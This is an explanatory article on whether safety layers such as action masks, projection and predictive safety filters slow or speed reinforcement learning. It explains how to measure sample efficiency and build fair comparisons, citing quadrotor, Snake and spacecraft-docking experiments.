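# Does a safety layer slow learning? Constraint enforcement and the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning

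## Reinforcement learning with a safety layer

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the outcome, and it changes its behaviour to score higher later. Because it learns by trying things, it will also try actions that damage equipment or injure people, which is a serious obstacle to training robots or vehicles outside a simulator. One remedy is a safety layer, a component that removes, overrides or corrects unsafe actions before they reach the environment.

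The layer also changes the experience the agent learns from. Researchers disagree about whether the agent will then need more or less experience to become good at its task.

### The training loop

A drone that delivers parcels in a town might have to stay below a ceiling of 50 metres. Its state at any moment includes its position, speed and remaining battery. The agent picks an action, such as a climb of two metres. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, including the wind and the drone's own motors, then produces a new state and a reward, perhaps 100 points for a delivery and minus one for every moment in the air. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes most algorithms as repeating one cycle, in which the agent observes the state, acts, observes the reward and the next state, and uses these records to update its behaviour. Each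 record of state, action, reward and next state is called a transition and takes one environment step to produce. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end, which here is a single flight.

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action for each state or assign probabilities to several. Training aims for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

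G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting thus favours the quicker route.

A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. A state may pay nothing at once and still have a high value because good rewards tend to follow it. Many algorithms estimate a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). One of the simplest, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step:

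Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The effect of a distant consequence therefore spreads backward through the estimates one step at a time. If the drone loses 100 points for breaching the ceiling, the agent first learns that the final climb was bad. It needs further visits to learn to avoid the fast approach that had already made the breach inevitable. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected.

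An agent learns little about actions it never tries, so it has to explore, for instance by acting at random in a small fraction of steps. Exploration produces many of the unsafe actions in training, and a safety layer restricts it more directly than any other part of learning.

### Old data, new data and the count of steps

Algorithms differ in which transitions they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm needs data from the policy it is currently improving. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual example, collects a batch of transitions with the current policy, uses it for a few rounds of updates and then discards it. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, such as an earlier version of its own or a human operator's. Q-learning is off-policy, as are deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which handle continuous actions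 such as motor forces. These algorithms can store old transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them many times.

Reusing data reduces the interaction needed with the environment. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends off-policy methods where robot time is expensive and PPO, an on-policy method, where a simulator can easily supply fresh data, but warns that stale data and repeated updates can introduce error. The choice between off-policy and on-policy methods also matters with a safety layer, because the drone may execute an action its policy did not choose. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that off-policy algorithms are designed to learn from such actions, while on-policy algorithms are not.

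Sample efficiency is how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. A learning curve plots performance against the number of environment steps used for training. If one drone agent reaches an average return of 80 after 200,000 steps and another after 300,000, the first is more sample-efficient at that level, though the second could reach a return of 95 in fewer steps.

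A method can need fewer environment steps and still take longer to train, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists episodes, wall-clock time and the delay before each action as separate quantities. A safety layer that solves an optimisation problem before every action could add hours to training without adding any environment steps.

### Hard constraints and cost budgets

A rule such as "stay below 50 metres" is a hard constraint if it must hold at every step of every run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a requirement that the probability of never entering a failure state equal 1.

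Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement, the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop above, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The constrained version adds a cost c to each step alongside the reward, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

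E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

E is the average over all runs the policy might produce, and d is the cost budget, which single runs may exceed.

Suppose the drone incurs a cost of 1 for each step above the 50-metre ceiling, with a budget of 1 per flight and no discounting. One policy keeps the drone below the ceiling on 99 flights in 100, but on the remaining flight a gust pushes it above the ceiling for 60 steps, among other aircraft. The average cost is 60/100 = 0.6, so the policy meets its budget even though one flight in 100 breaks the rule. A second policy exceeds the ceiling for one step on every flight. Its average cost is exactly 1, so it also meets the budget, although every flight breaks the rule. The average cost does not show this difference, so Bista recommends that experimenters also report the share of steps in violation and the worst violation.

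The two requirements coincide when the cost budget is zero. Costs here are never negative, so an average of zero forces a cost of zero in practically every run. Oh and colleagues accordingly treat the hard constraint as this limiting case. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes an intermediate requirement, under which a layer permits an action if the lowest achievable risk of failure over the next h steps stays below a threshold. The threshold applies separately at each step, so the agent's total risk over a flight can exceed it.

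The timing of the requirement also matters, because a policy may satisfy a constraint at the end of training after violating it thousands of times. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) set the stricter goal of no violations during training, because they had physical systems such as data-centre cooling in mind.

To enforce a hard constraint, a layer usually has to account for more than the next state. A drone at 49 metres is below the ceiling, but if it is climbing fast, there may be no action that can stop it in time. The layer must therefore block actions that lead to such a state as well as actions that break the constraint immediately. This requires a model of how the drone moves, and where the model is uncertain, a cautious designer has the layer block any action it cannot verify as safe. Krasowski and colleagues state that the actions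 a layer can verify as safe are a subset of those that are safe. A layer is permissive if it can verify most of the safe actions.

### Mask, replace, project, penalise

Suppose the drone hovers at 48 metres, each action changes its altitude by −5 to +5 metres, and momentum has no effect. The current policy favours +5, which would take the drone to 53 metres.

An action mask restricts the agent to the permitted range, −5 to +2, before it chooses an action. The agent still chooses freely within that range. The learning algorithm must accept the restriction as an input, as some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning already do.

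Action replacement takes place after the agent has chosen an action. If the agent proposes +5 and the layer finds it unsafe, the layer executes a different action, which need not resemble the proposal. The replacement may be a fixed backup, such as hovering, or a random draw from the permitted range.

Action projection also intervenes after the agent has chosen, but it replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The drone climbs 2 metres because +2 is the permitted action nearest to +5. Proposals of +3 and +4 would also have become +2, an effect that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing.

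A penalty method allows every action, so the drone rises to 53 metres and the learning algorithm receives the reward minus a weight times the safety cost. The designer can fix the weight in advance or let it adjust during training, in which case it increases when safety costs exceed the budget.

A penalty is the natural alternative to a safety layer, but it does not block unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Designers can also combine the two by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes.

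Dalal and colleagues gave the name "safety layer" to one projection method, in which an extra final layer on the policy's neural network computes the smallest change to the action that satisfies the constraints. They called the name "purely a semantical choice". Here it also covers masks and replacement. Researchers in related work write about shields, which they usually compute from a finite model of the environment, and safety filters, a term from control engineering for components that often work directly on continuous motion.

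### Why a layer might slow learning, and why it might speed it up

Oh and colleagues describe a common view that safety filtering hinders learning, but also mention earlier reports that it speeds learning up. Each effect has a plausible mechanism.

The first argument for a slowdown is that a safety layer limits exploration. If the drone's layer enforces a 40-metre ceiling to guarantee 50 metres in uncertain wind, the agent never discovers that the shortest route passes over a 42-metre roof, and it spends its steps refining a detour. A perfectly permissive layer avoids that loss but still keeps the agent from experiencing unsafe states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* raises the possibility that visiting such states helps an agent generalise and understand its task.

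A layer can also hide the consequences of the agent's choices. When the agent proposes +5 and the layer lets the drone climb only 2 metres, the reward is for the 2-metre climb. An algorithm that attributes this reward to +5 has no evidence that +5 was a bad choice, and its policy may keep proposing it. To the agent, the drone and the layer form a single environment, the filtered environment, in which +5 really is harmless. Bista warns experimenters that when many different proposals result in the same executed action, an agent can appear from its proposals to be exploring widely while the drone repeats the same action.

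Some researchers have long expected safety constraints to speed up learning instead. Krasowski and colleagues report that early work combining safety with reinforcement learning, dating back to the 1990s, aimed to focus learning on relevant or safe regions and make it converge faster. Dalal and colleagues note that a penalised agent has to violate its constraints often enough for the penalties to propagate backward through its value estimates. An agent with a safety layer can use those steps to work on its task. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the benefit should be greatest where rewards are sparse, so that the agent rarely receives any signal about its task.

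Ending an episode at the first failure also limits how much of the task the agent sees. In the simulations of Dalal and colleagues, an episode stops as soon as the agent violates a constraint. Under that rule, a drone early in training might end most of its flights within a dozen steps. A crash at step 12 uses up only 12 steps, but these short flights all cover the area around the launch pad, so the drone sees little of the far end of the route, where the reward is. With a layer that keeps it in the air, the drone can see more of the route in the same number of steps.

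A safety layer may also make the learning problem smaller. If the layer enforces the ceiling, the agent does not have to learn about it, and the designer can write a simpler reward. This saving depends on a model that somebody built or data that somebody collected outside the training run, and a count of training steps does not include that work.

These mechanisms can operate together. A layer could prevent thousands of early crashes and later keep the drone from a better route close to the ceiling, so the learning curve would rise sooner but level off lower. The size of these effects depends partly on how often the layer intervenes. On a route where the agent never tries to fly above 30 metres, a permissive layer changes almost nothing, and the agent learns as fast as it would without one.

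## Turning a learning curve into a measure of speed

A claim such as "ten times faster" reduces the many performance figures in a learning curve to a single ratio. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in their guide to running experiments, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, that the field has no agreed definition of learning speed, so researchers have to choose the ratio themselves.

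The choice of measure can decide whether a safety layer appears to help. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated four-rotor drone with and without a safety layer. The layer made learning ten times faster by one measure and 2.5 times faster by another, but probably slower in wall-clock time.

### The quadrotor experiment

The simulated drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, had to follow a point that moved once around a figure of eight in five seconds. The agent set the thrust of the rotors 50 times a second, so each episode had 250 steps. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the drone's distance from the moving point in metres, so a perfect flight would have a return of 250. A perfect flight would also violate the constraints, because the permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure of eight. Other constraints limited the drone's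 speed, tilt and rotation.

The safety layer was a predictive safety filter, a kind of action projection that looks several steps ahead. Before each action, the filter uses a model of the drone to search for a sequence of 20 actions, covering the next 0.4 seconds. The first action must be as close as possible to the one the agent proposed, and the drone must satisfy the constraints throughout the sequence and end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe from then on. The filter executes the first action and repeats the search at the next step.

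Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training:

- They sent every training action through the filter.
- They penalised corrections by subtracting from the reward α times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. A large correction therefore costs the agent more than a small one.
- They started episodes only in safe states. The program draws a random starting state and checks whether the filter can find a safe sequence from there. If it cannot, the program draws again.

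To find out what each change contributed, they ran an ablation, using PPO to train agents with all eight combinations of the three changes. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance events. Safe resets clearly improved the speed of learning and the final return, though they also change the states from which the agent learns. Penalising corrections made the control smoother and raised the return, depending on α. Filtering removed nearly all violations during training. Agents trained with all three changes learned fastest and had the highest return.

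The researchers tested every finished agent with the filter on, including those that had trained without it. With the filter on, the baseline, which had none of the three changes, averaged a return of 200.2, and the agent with all three averaged 214.1. With the filter off, the baseline averaged 222.1 and the agent with all three changes averaged only 31.2. The results below therefore show how quickly an agent learns to fly with a filter. An agent that must later fly without one would need a different test.

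### Ten times faster or 2.5 times faster

The most direct measure of speed is the number of steps to a common threshold. If m(t) is the performance after t environment steps and τ is the threshold, it is

T(τ) = min { t : m(t) ≥ τ }

A second measure replaces the common threshold with a fraction f of each method's own final return:

T_own(f) = min { t : m(t) ≥ f · m(t_end) }

Agents trained with action filtering and safe resets reached 80% of their own final return ten times faster than the plain baseline. They passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps.

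Measuring speed against a method's own final return can make a poor method look fast. An agent that reached a return of 20 after 1,000 steps and never improved would have an excellent score. Here, the filtered agent with all three changes reached 80% of its final return much sooner than the baseline did, even though its target was higher, at about 171 compared with 160.

The two ratios differ because most of the advantage came early. Suppose the filtered agent needed t steps to reach 80% of its final return, about 171, and u steps to reach 200. The baseline then needed 10t steps to reach 80% of its own final return, 160, and 2.5u steps to reach 200. It must have passed 160 before 200, so 2.5u > 10t, which means u > 4t. The filtered agent therefore spent more than three quarters of its u steps going from about 171 to 200, and the baseline made up much of the difference over that stretch.

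A safety layer can also raise performance before the agent has learned anything, because it keeps an untrained drone in the air. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call this initial gain a jumpstart and measure it separately. A jumpstart lets the agent reach any performance threshold sooner, even if it improves no faster afterwards.

The threshold of 200 is also a problem because it almost equals the plain baseline's final return of 200.2, so that agent's curve had probably become nearly flat by then. There, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the number of steps needed to reach it. If the threshold were 205, the baseline's average return would never have reached it, and there would be no speed ratio. Meyer, Ufrecht and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* that, unless an algorithm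 is proven to converge to the best policy, the number of samples it needs is well defined only for a stated threshold.

Fixing a rule in advance makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the threshold at 99% of the best final performance of any method in the comparison. Applied to the average returns in the quadrotor study, this rule gives a threshold of 212. No agent that trained without the filter reached it. Neither did the filtered agent with α = 10, which ended at 210.7, although it was the fastest of the filtered agents in the comparison with penalised baselines. Taylor and Stone suggest comparing methods over a range of thresholds, which is more representative but produces a curve instead of a single number.

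An agent can also cross a threshold by chance before it has a sound policy. Patterson and colleagues suggest waiting until performance has stayed above the threshold for, say, three consecutive measurements, though they admit that the number three has no theoretical basis. With a much longer wait, the result would start to reflect stability instead of speed.

All these ratios also depend on the baseline. The plain baseline paid nothing for breaking a constraint, so its reward gave it no reason to avoid one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore also trained agents without a filter that lost β points of reward for each violation. The fastest filtered agent reached 80% of its final return seven times faster than the fastest of these, and it passed a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps. The gain in final return fell from 7.3% over the plain baseline to 2.0% over the best penalised one.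 (The average returns in their results give slightly smaller gains, 6.9% and 1.8%.)

The pattern was similar when trained controllers flew a real Crazyflie drone. The best filtered agent had an average return of 316, compared with 264 for the plain baseline and 312 for the baseline trained with a penalty. Its gain was therefore 20% over the plain baseline but less than 2% over the penalised one.

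### Curves that cross

The simplest alternative to a threshold is the return at a fixed budget, m(B), where B is the number of environment steps allowed for each method. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, describe a fixed budget as a vertical cut through the curves and a fixed threshold as a horizontal cut. They prefer the horizontal cut because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, whereas nobody can say in general how much harder it is to achieve a 7% higher return. For the quadrotor, we can at least convert returns into tracking errors. If the drone stayed at a constant distance from the moving point, a return of 200 would mean an error of about 33 centimetres, and a return of 214 an error of about 28.

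The budget should be measured in steps rather than episodes. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100. The first agent may look like the faster learner in the second episode, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

A fixed budget also leaves out everything that happened before the budget ran out. The area under the learning curve includes it. If an experimenter measures performance m₁, m₂, … at steps t₁, t₂, …, the area is

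A = Σ ½ (mₖ + mₖ₊₁)(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

Dividing by the total number of steps gives the average return over training. Here are two invented agents, one with a cautious safety layer and one without a layer:

| Environment steps | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with the layer | 0 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Return without the layer | 0 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

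With a return threshold of 60, the agent with the layer is twice as fast, needing 100,000 steps instead of 200,000. At a fixed budget of 500,000 steps, the agent without the layer has the higher return, 100 compared with 80. The area under the curve is 34 million for both, which is an average return of 68.

The tie depends on when the experiment ends. Had it stopped after 400,000 steps, the agent with the layer would have led by an average of 65 to 60. If both agents continued at their final level to 600,000 steps, the other agent would lead by 73 to 70. Taylor and Stone warn that, with enough training, a method that quickly reaches a good level ends up with less total reward than a slow method with a slightly higher plateau. They consider the area under the curve most suitable for tasks with a natural duration.

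They also show that the ratio of two areas depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Areas of 1,000 and 500 differ by a factor of two. Adding a constant reward that raises both by 500 reduces that factor to 1.5, although neither agent behaves differently. Fractions of the final return and percentage gains also depend on the zero point.

The area under a learning curve can come from the returns an agent collects while it trains or from separate tests of its current policy. Patterson and colleagues stress that these quantities differ, because exploration lowers the returns during training but not during tests.

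Different measures also give different results in real comparisons. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each method for 500 million steps on *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks with cost budgets. They gave each method a score of roughly 0 to 1 by dividing the area under its learning curve by the length of training and by the best final return of any constraint-aware method. This score ranked the methods differently than final return did. A penalty method called P3O had the highest average score, 0.59, and learned faster than two other penalty methods on five of eight tasks. It also violated the cost budget most during training on nearly every task.

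### Runs that never reach the threshold

In the invented example, the agent with the layer never reaches a return of 90. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) advises anyone who uses a fixed target to define how to treat such runs. Statisticians call these runs right-censored, because the experimenter knows only that the number of steps needed to reach the target exceeds the budget.

Suppose a researcher trains five agents for up to a million steps each. Three reach the threshold, after 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 steps, and two never do. The average depends heavily on what happens to those two:

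- If the researcher drops them, the average is 400,000 steps. This is too low, because it leaves out the slowest runs.
- If the researcher enters the budget of a million steps for each, the average is 640,000. This is only a lower bound, because both runs would have needed more than a million.
- Hansen and colleagues divide the steps spent in all runs by the number of successful runs, which gives 3.2 million / 3, or about 1.07 million. It estimates the total cost of starting again from scratch until one run succeeds.

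The median is 500,000 steps no matter how long the two failed runs would have taken. It can be calculated without assuming anything about failed runs as long as more than half of the runs succeed.

*Run2Survive* (2020), a paper on choosing between algorithms by their running time, rejects the first two treatments. Dropping the unfinished runs discards the information that they exceeded the limit, and filling in a default value can strongly bias the result when many runs are unfinished. The restart average is undefined if every run fails, and Hansen and colleagues warn that it can be too pessimistic if fewer than half succeed and the runs ended only because the experimenter's budget ran out.

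Meyer and colleagues, who compared quantum and classical learning algorithms, avoid averaging the step counts. At each step t, they compute P(t), the share of runs whose performance is at or above the threshold. They then count the steps at which this share is below a required level δ:

S = Σ 1[ P(t) < δ ]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.5, the five runs above give S = 500,000 if the successful agents stay above the threshold. If some of them later drop below it and the share falls below one half again, S also includes the steps taken while the share is below one half. If the share never reaches δ, S equals the whole budget and is again only a lower bound. The researchers used 100 runs for each configuration, compared with five in the quadrotor study.

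If no baseline run reaches the threshold, the speed ratio can only be bounded from below. In *ACDC* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, the new method reached its threshold on one task after 75 rounds of training, while every baseline failed. The ratio is therefore known only to exceed the number of rounds in the budget divided by 75.

An averaged learning curve can hide the same problem. The plain quadrotor baseline ended at an average of 200.2, so some of its five runs probably finished below the threshold of 200. The average curve still crosses the threshold and gives a definite step count. Readers need to know how many runs reached the threshold as well as how many steps the average curve took.

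### Steps per violation

None of these measures counts unsafe actions. Steps per violation, N / V, is the number of training steps divided by the number that broke a constraint. Researchers often report the inverse. For example, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) requires that at most 10% of sampled steps be dangerous.

The quadrotor's filter greatly reduced constraint violations. The plain baseline violated a constraint in 82.8% of its training steps, and the best penalised baseline did so in 67.0%. With all three changes, the share fell to 0.22%, or one step in 455. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the constraints, penalising small breaches rather than forbidding them, so that the filter's search would always have a solution.

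The gap was much smaller in the simulator used to prepare controllers for the real drone. There the filter's model was less accurate, and its allowance for error did not cover the worst outliers. The filtered agents violated constraints in 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, depending on α, against 14.3% for the penalised baseline. The difference between 11.9% and 14.3% is small compared with the spread between runs.

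Steps per violation does not measure whether the agent has learned its task, so a drone that hovers in one safe spot gets a perfect score. Bista recommends adding safety to the threshold, for example by counting the steps until service quality exceeds 0.85 while the violation rate stays below 0.01. Probably none of the unfiltered quadrotor agents would have met a similar threshold that required a return of 200 and violations in fewer than 1% of training steps.

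The count also gives every violation the same weight. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) therefore reports how far the cost exceeds its limit in the episodes that violate it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) measures the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, which distinguishes brief violations from long ones.

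For tasks with a cost budget d, Tomilin and colleagues average max(C(t) − d, 0) / d over all of training, where C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps. A value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the budget. On a task in which a simulated humanoid had to obey a speed limit, every method met the budget at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

### Steps and clock time

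The clock time to a threshold is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step:

W(τ) = T(τ) · w

*FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on training robots quickly, divides running time into time spent in the environment and time spent on the algorithm's calculations. A safety layer adds a third part, the time its own calculations take.

With all three changes, a training step for the quadrotor took 11.6 milliseconds, five times as long as the plain baseline's 2.3. If the 2.5-fold saving in steps holds for this version, the filtered agent needs 5 / 2.5 = 2 times as much clock time as the plain baseline to reach a return of 200. Compared with the fastest penalised baseline, each step also took five times as long, but the saving in steps was only 1.8-fold, so the filtered agent needed about 2.8 times as much clock time.

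These figures depend on a very fast simulator. The simulator for the real drone also ran the Crazyflie's internal software, and a step took 14.4 milliseconds without the filter and 16.4 with it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the baseline's steps as 13% faster and attribute the smaller gap to the slower simulator. But the filter also added less time per step, 2.0 milliseconds instead of 9.3, probably because it looked 10 steps ahead instead of 20 and used a simpler model of the drone. If it had still added 9.3 milliseconds, a step would have taken about 65% longer than the baseline's.

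A safety layer saves clock time when it reduces the number of steps by a larger factor than it lengthens each step. The filter adds 9.3 milliseconds to each step and reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2.5, so it would save time in a simulator where a step without the filter takes more than 6.2 milliseconds. Against the fastest penalised baseline, the threshold is 13.5 milliseconds. Both figures assume that the saving in steps would be the same in another simulator.

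Clock time also depends on the programming and the hardware, so Hansen and colleagues count evaluations instead. With parallel computing, a method that learns more slowly per step can learn faster by the clock. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained agents with cost budgets in 2,000 to 8,000 copies of an environment at once. On navigation tasks, these agents generally reached lower returns than conventional training after the same number of steps, but they improved much sooner by the clock. With 8,000 copies, they achieved similar returns in far less time.

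The same reversal occurs without safety constraints. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that PPO, running in 2,048 parallel environments, often reached good performance in less time than SAC, even though it needed more steps. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents that learn a model of their environment can be sample-efficient but slow to train, because building and using the model takes computing time.

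A physical drone has to train in real time. At 50 actions a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds with or without a filter, provided the filter finishes its search in time. Cutting the number of steps by a factor of 2.5 would therefore cut flying time by the same factor. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did not test this, since they trained all their agents in simulation and flew only the finished controllers.

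## Choosing a fair comparison

A gap between two learning curves combines the effects of every difference between the experiment's two groups of agents, or arms. If the agents with a safety layer also start their episodes in easier states, the curves alone cannot show how much of the gap the layer caused.

Such differences have produced misleading results. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe trying to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original source code. They found three inconsistencies: only the safe agents were given easier starting states, only the ordinary agents had to learn what to do after a crash, and only the safe methods were carefully tuned. Once they corrected these, almost all the claimed improvement disappeared. They do not name the studies or give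 the corrected figures, so it is unclear how widespread the problem was.

### Starting states

An agent learns little about staying safe from an episode that begins in a state where no action can prevent a violation. If only the agents with a safety layer avoid such starts, the comparison favours the layer. In the quadrotor experiment, safe resets alone sped up learning.

The remedy is to give the baseline the same resets without filtering its actions, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did in one arm of their ablation. All agents also need to start the final tests from the same states, and the researchers used the same 100 safe states for every agent.

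### Ending the episode at a violation

A rule that ends an episode at the first violation mostly affects the baseline, because an effective safety layer prevents violations. The rule can help or harm the baseline.

The rule helps when the steps after a violation teach the agent nothing useful. *DeepMimic* (2018), a study of simulated characters that learn physical skills, notes that without early endings the first training data consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, estimate the saving for a simplified case. The task has a finite number of states, every action has a certain outcome, and an agent that enters an unsafe state cannot leave the unsafe region. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. If U of the S states are unsafe, ending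 episodes at a violation can reduce the worst-case regret by a factor of at least

S / (S − U + 1)

The factor is 100/51, or about 2, when 50 of 100 states are unsafe, and about 9 when 90 are. But the bound for ordinary training comes from a task in which every policy is allowed, so the factor compares worst-case guarantees and does not predict the gap between two agents on the same task.

Ending episodes early can also slow learning by keeping the agent near its starting states. Sun and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with their approach. In the quadrotor study, ending episodes at a violation kept unfiltered agents from converging, so the researchers let the episodes continue.

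Ending an episode also removes all later rewards. This works as a penalty if most rewards are positive, but if most are negative, the agent gains by failing quickly. Hamilton and colleagues avoided that problem in a pendulum-balancing task by adding 5 to the reward at every step.

The hidden penalty can be large. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies policies that learn from an expert's emergency stops. In one test, the researchers ended the episode at each stop but set the explicit penalty to zero. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Their remedy was truncation, which ends the episode but still counts the value the agent could have earned afterwards. If the explicit penalty for a stop is e, truncation changes the target for the value estimate from −e to −e + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

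Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending an episode after a crash, from which a real vehicle could not recover, but not necessarily after a recoverable violation such as speeding. Because ending episodes at violations can help or hurt learning, an experimenter could also train the baseline with and without this rule and compare the safety layer with the better result.

### Tuning and reward terms

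Unequal tuning favours the method that was tuned more, which is usually the new one. When Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on a pushing task, the ranking depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. At a rate of 0.0001, one method had the highest return, 49.8, and the next best had 20.9. At 0.001, the same method came last with 47.7, while the others reached between 51.4 and 60.2.

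Bista recommends giving each method a comparable chance to perform well and reporting the range of settings tried for each. The settings need not be identical. The quadrotor study did something similar for its penalties, trying four weights for the filtered agents and four for the unfiltered ones.

If only the agents with a safety layer are penalized, the penalties are another difference between them and the baseline. Penalizing the baseline for violations, as in the quadrotor study, fixes this.

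Without that penalty, the two arms may not have the same task. Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy satisfies it, and tight if that policy breaks it. "Do not fall over" is loose for a robot that must walk as fast as possible, since a fallen robot makes no progress. "Do not enter the lava" is tight if lava lies across the shortest route. If the reward does not penalize entering the lava, more training only makes the baseline better at crossing it.

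### Knowledge built into the layer

The model inside a layer also favours the agents that train with it, and equal resets or tuning do not remove this advantage.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) provide an extreme example in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake towards apples and tries not to collide. At each crossing, their shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next 15 steps from the positions of both snakes and a model of the opponent. A simple Q-learning agent received only the distance to the next apple.

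In 100 test games with the shield in place, the agent trained with it won 96, while the agent trained without it won 54. The agent trained without the shield had lost 100 points for every defeat in training, but its input did not show where the other snake was, so it probably could not have learned to avoid collisions however long it trained.

One remedy is to give the baseline the same knowledge through its reward. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a filter based on a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. In their navigation task, h was the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter changed the agent's velocity as little as possible while ensuring that

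rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The filter let the agent approach an obstacle quickly from far away but made it slow down as it came closer. In another arm, the researchers removed the filter and used the same formula to calculate a penalty. Those agents received the same information about obstacles but could still hit them.

Another check is to measure how well the built-in knowledge works without reinforcement learning. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles. Their full method combined learning from rewards with imitation of a hand-designed, filtered controller. In tests without a filter, 93.4% of the robots reached their goals, and no episode had a collision. Imitation alone achieved 93.2%, also without collisions. At these settings, nearly all of the performance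 came from the controller, though giving more weight to the reward raised the share of robots reaching their goals to as much as 97.9%.

### The 880-agent ablation

To measure what a safety layer contributes, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. For each task and algorithm, they kept the learning settings the same in every arm. They tested each trained agent 100 times with the layer and 100 times without it.

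One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions. It started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

The researchers compared five configurations:

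| Configuration | Layer during training | Penalty | Action the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | Proposed |
| Penalty only | No | For violations | Proposed |
| Layer only | Yes | None | Proposed |
| Layer and penalty | Yes | For interventions | Proposed |
| Corrected action | Yes | None | Executed |

They also compared four layers for docking. Two used action replacement with a backup controller, and two used action projection. In each pair, one layer relied on a set of safe states defined in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller to check whether it could keep the craft safe.

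On the pendulum, almost every configuration finished close to the maximum return of 1,000. PPO learned in fewer steps with the safety layer, but SAC learned more slowly with it unless interventions carried a penalty. Only PPO with corrected actions clearly failed, averaging a return of 307 without the layer.

The docking tasks separated the arms more clearly. These are the percentages of runs in which PPO agents docked successfully when tested without a layer:

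| Task and layer | Baseline | Penalty only | Layer only | Layer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, replacement, predefined set | 47 | 68 | 83 | 89 |
| 2D, replacement, simulated backup | 27 | 93 | 34 | 46 |
| 2D, projection, predefined set | 37 | 69 | 23 | 80 |
| 2D, projection, simulated backup | 20 | 76 | 19 | 77 |
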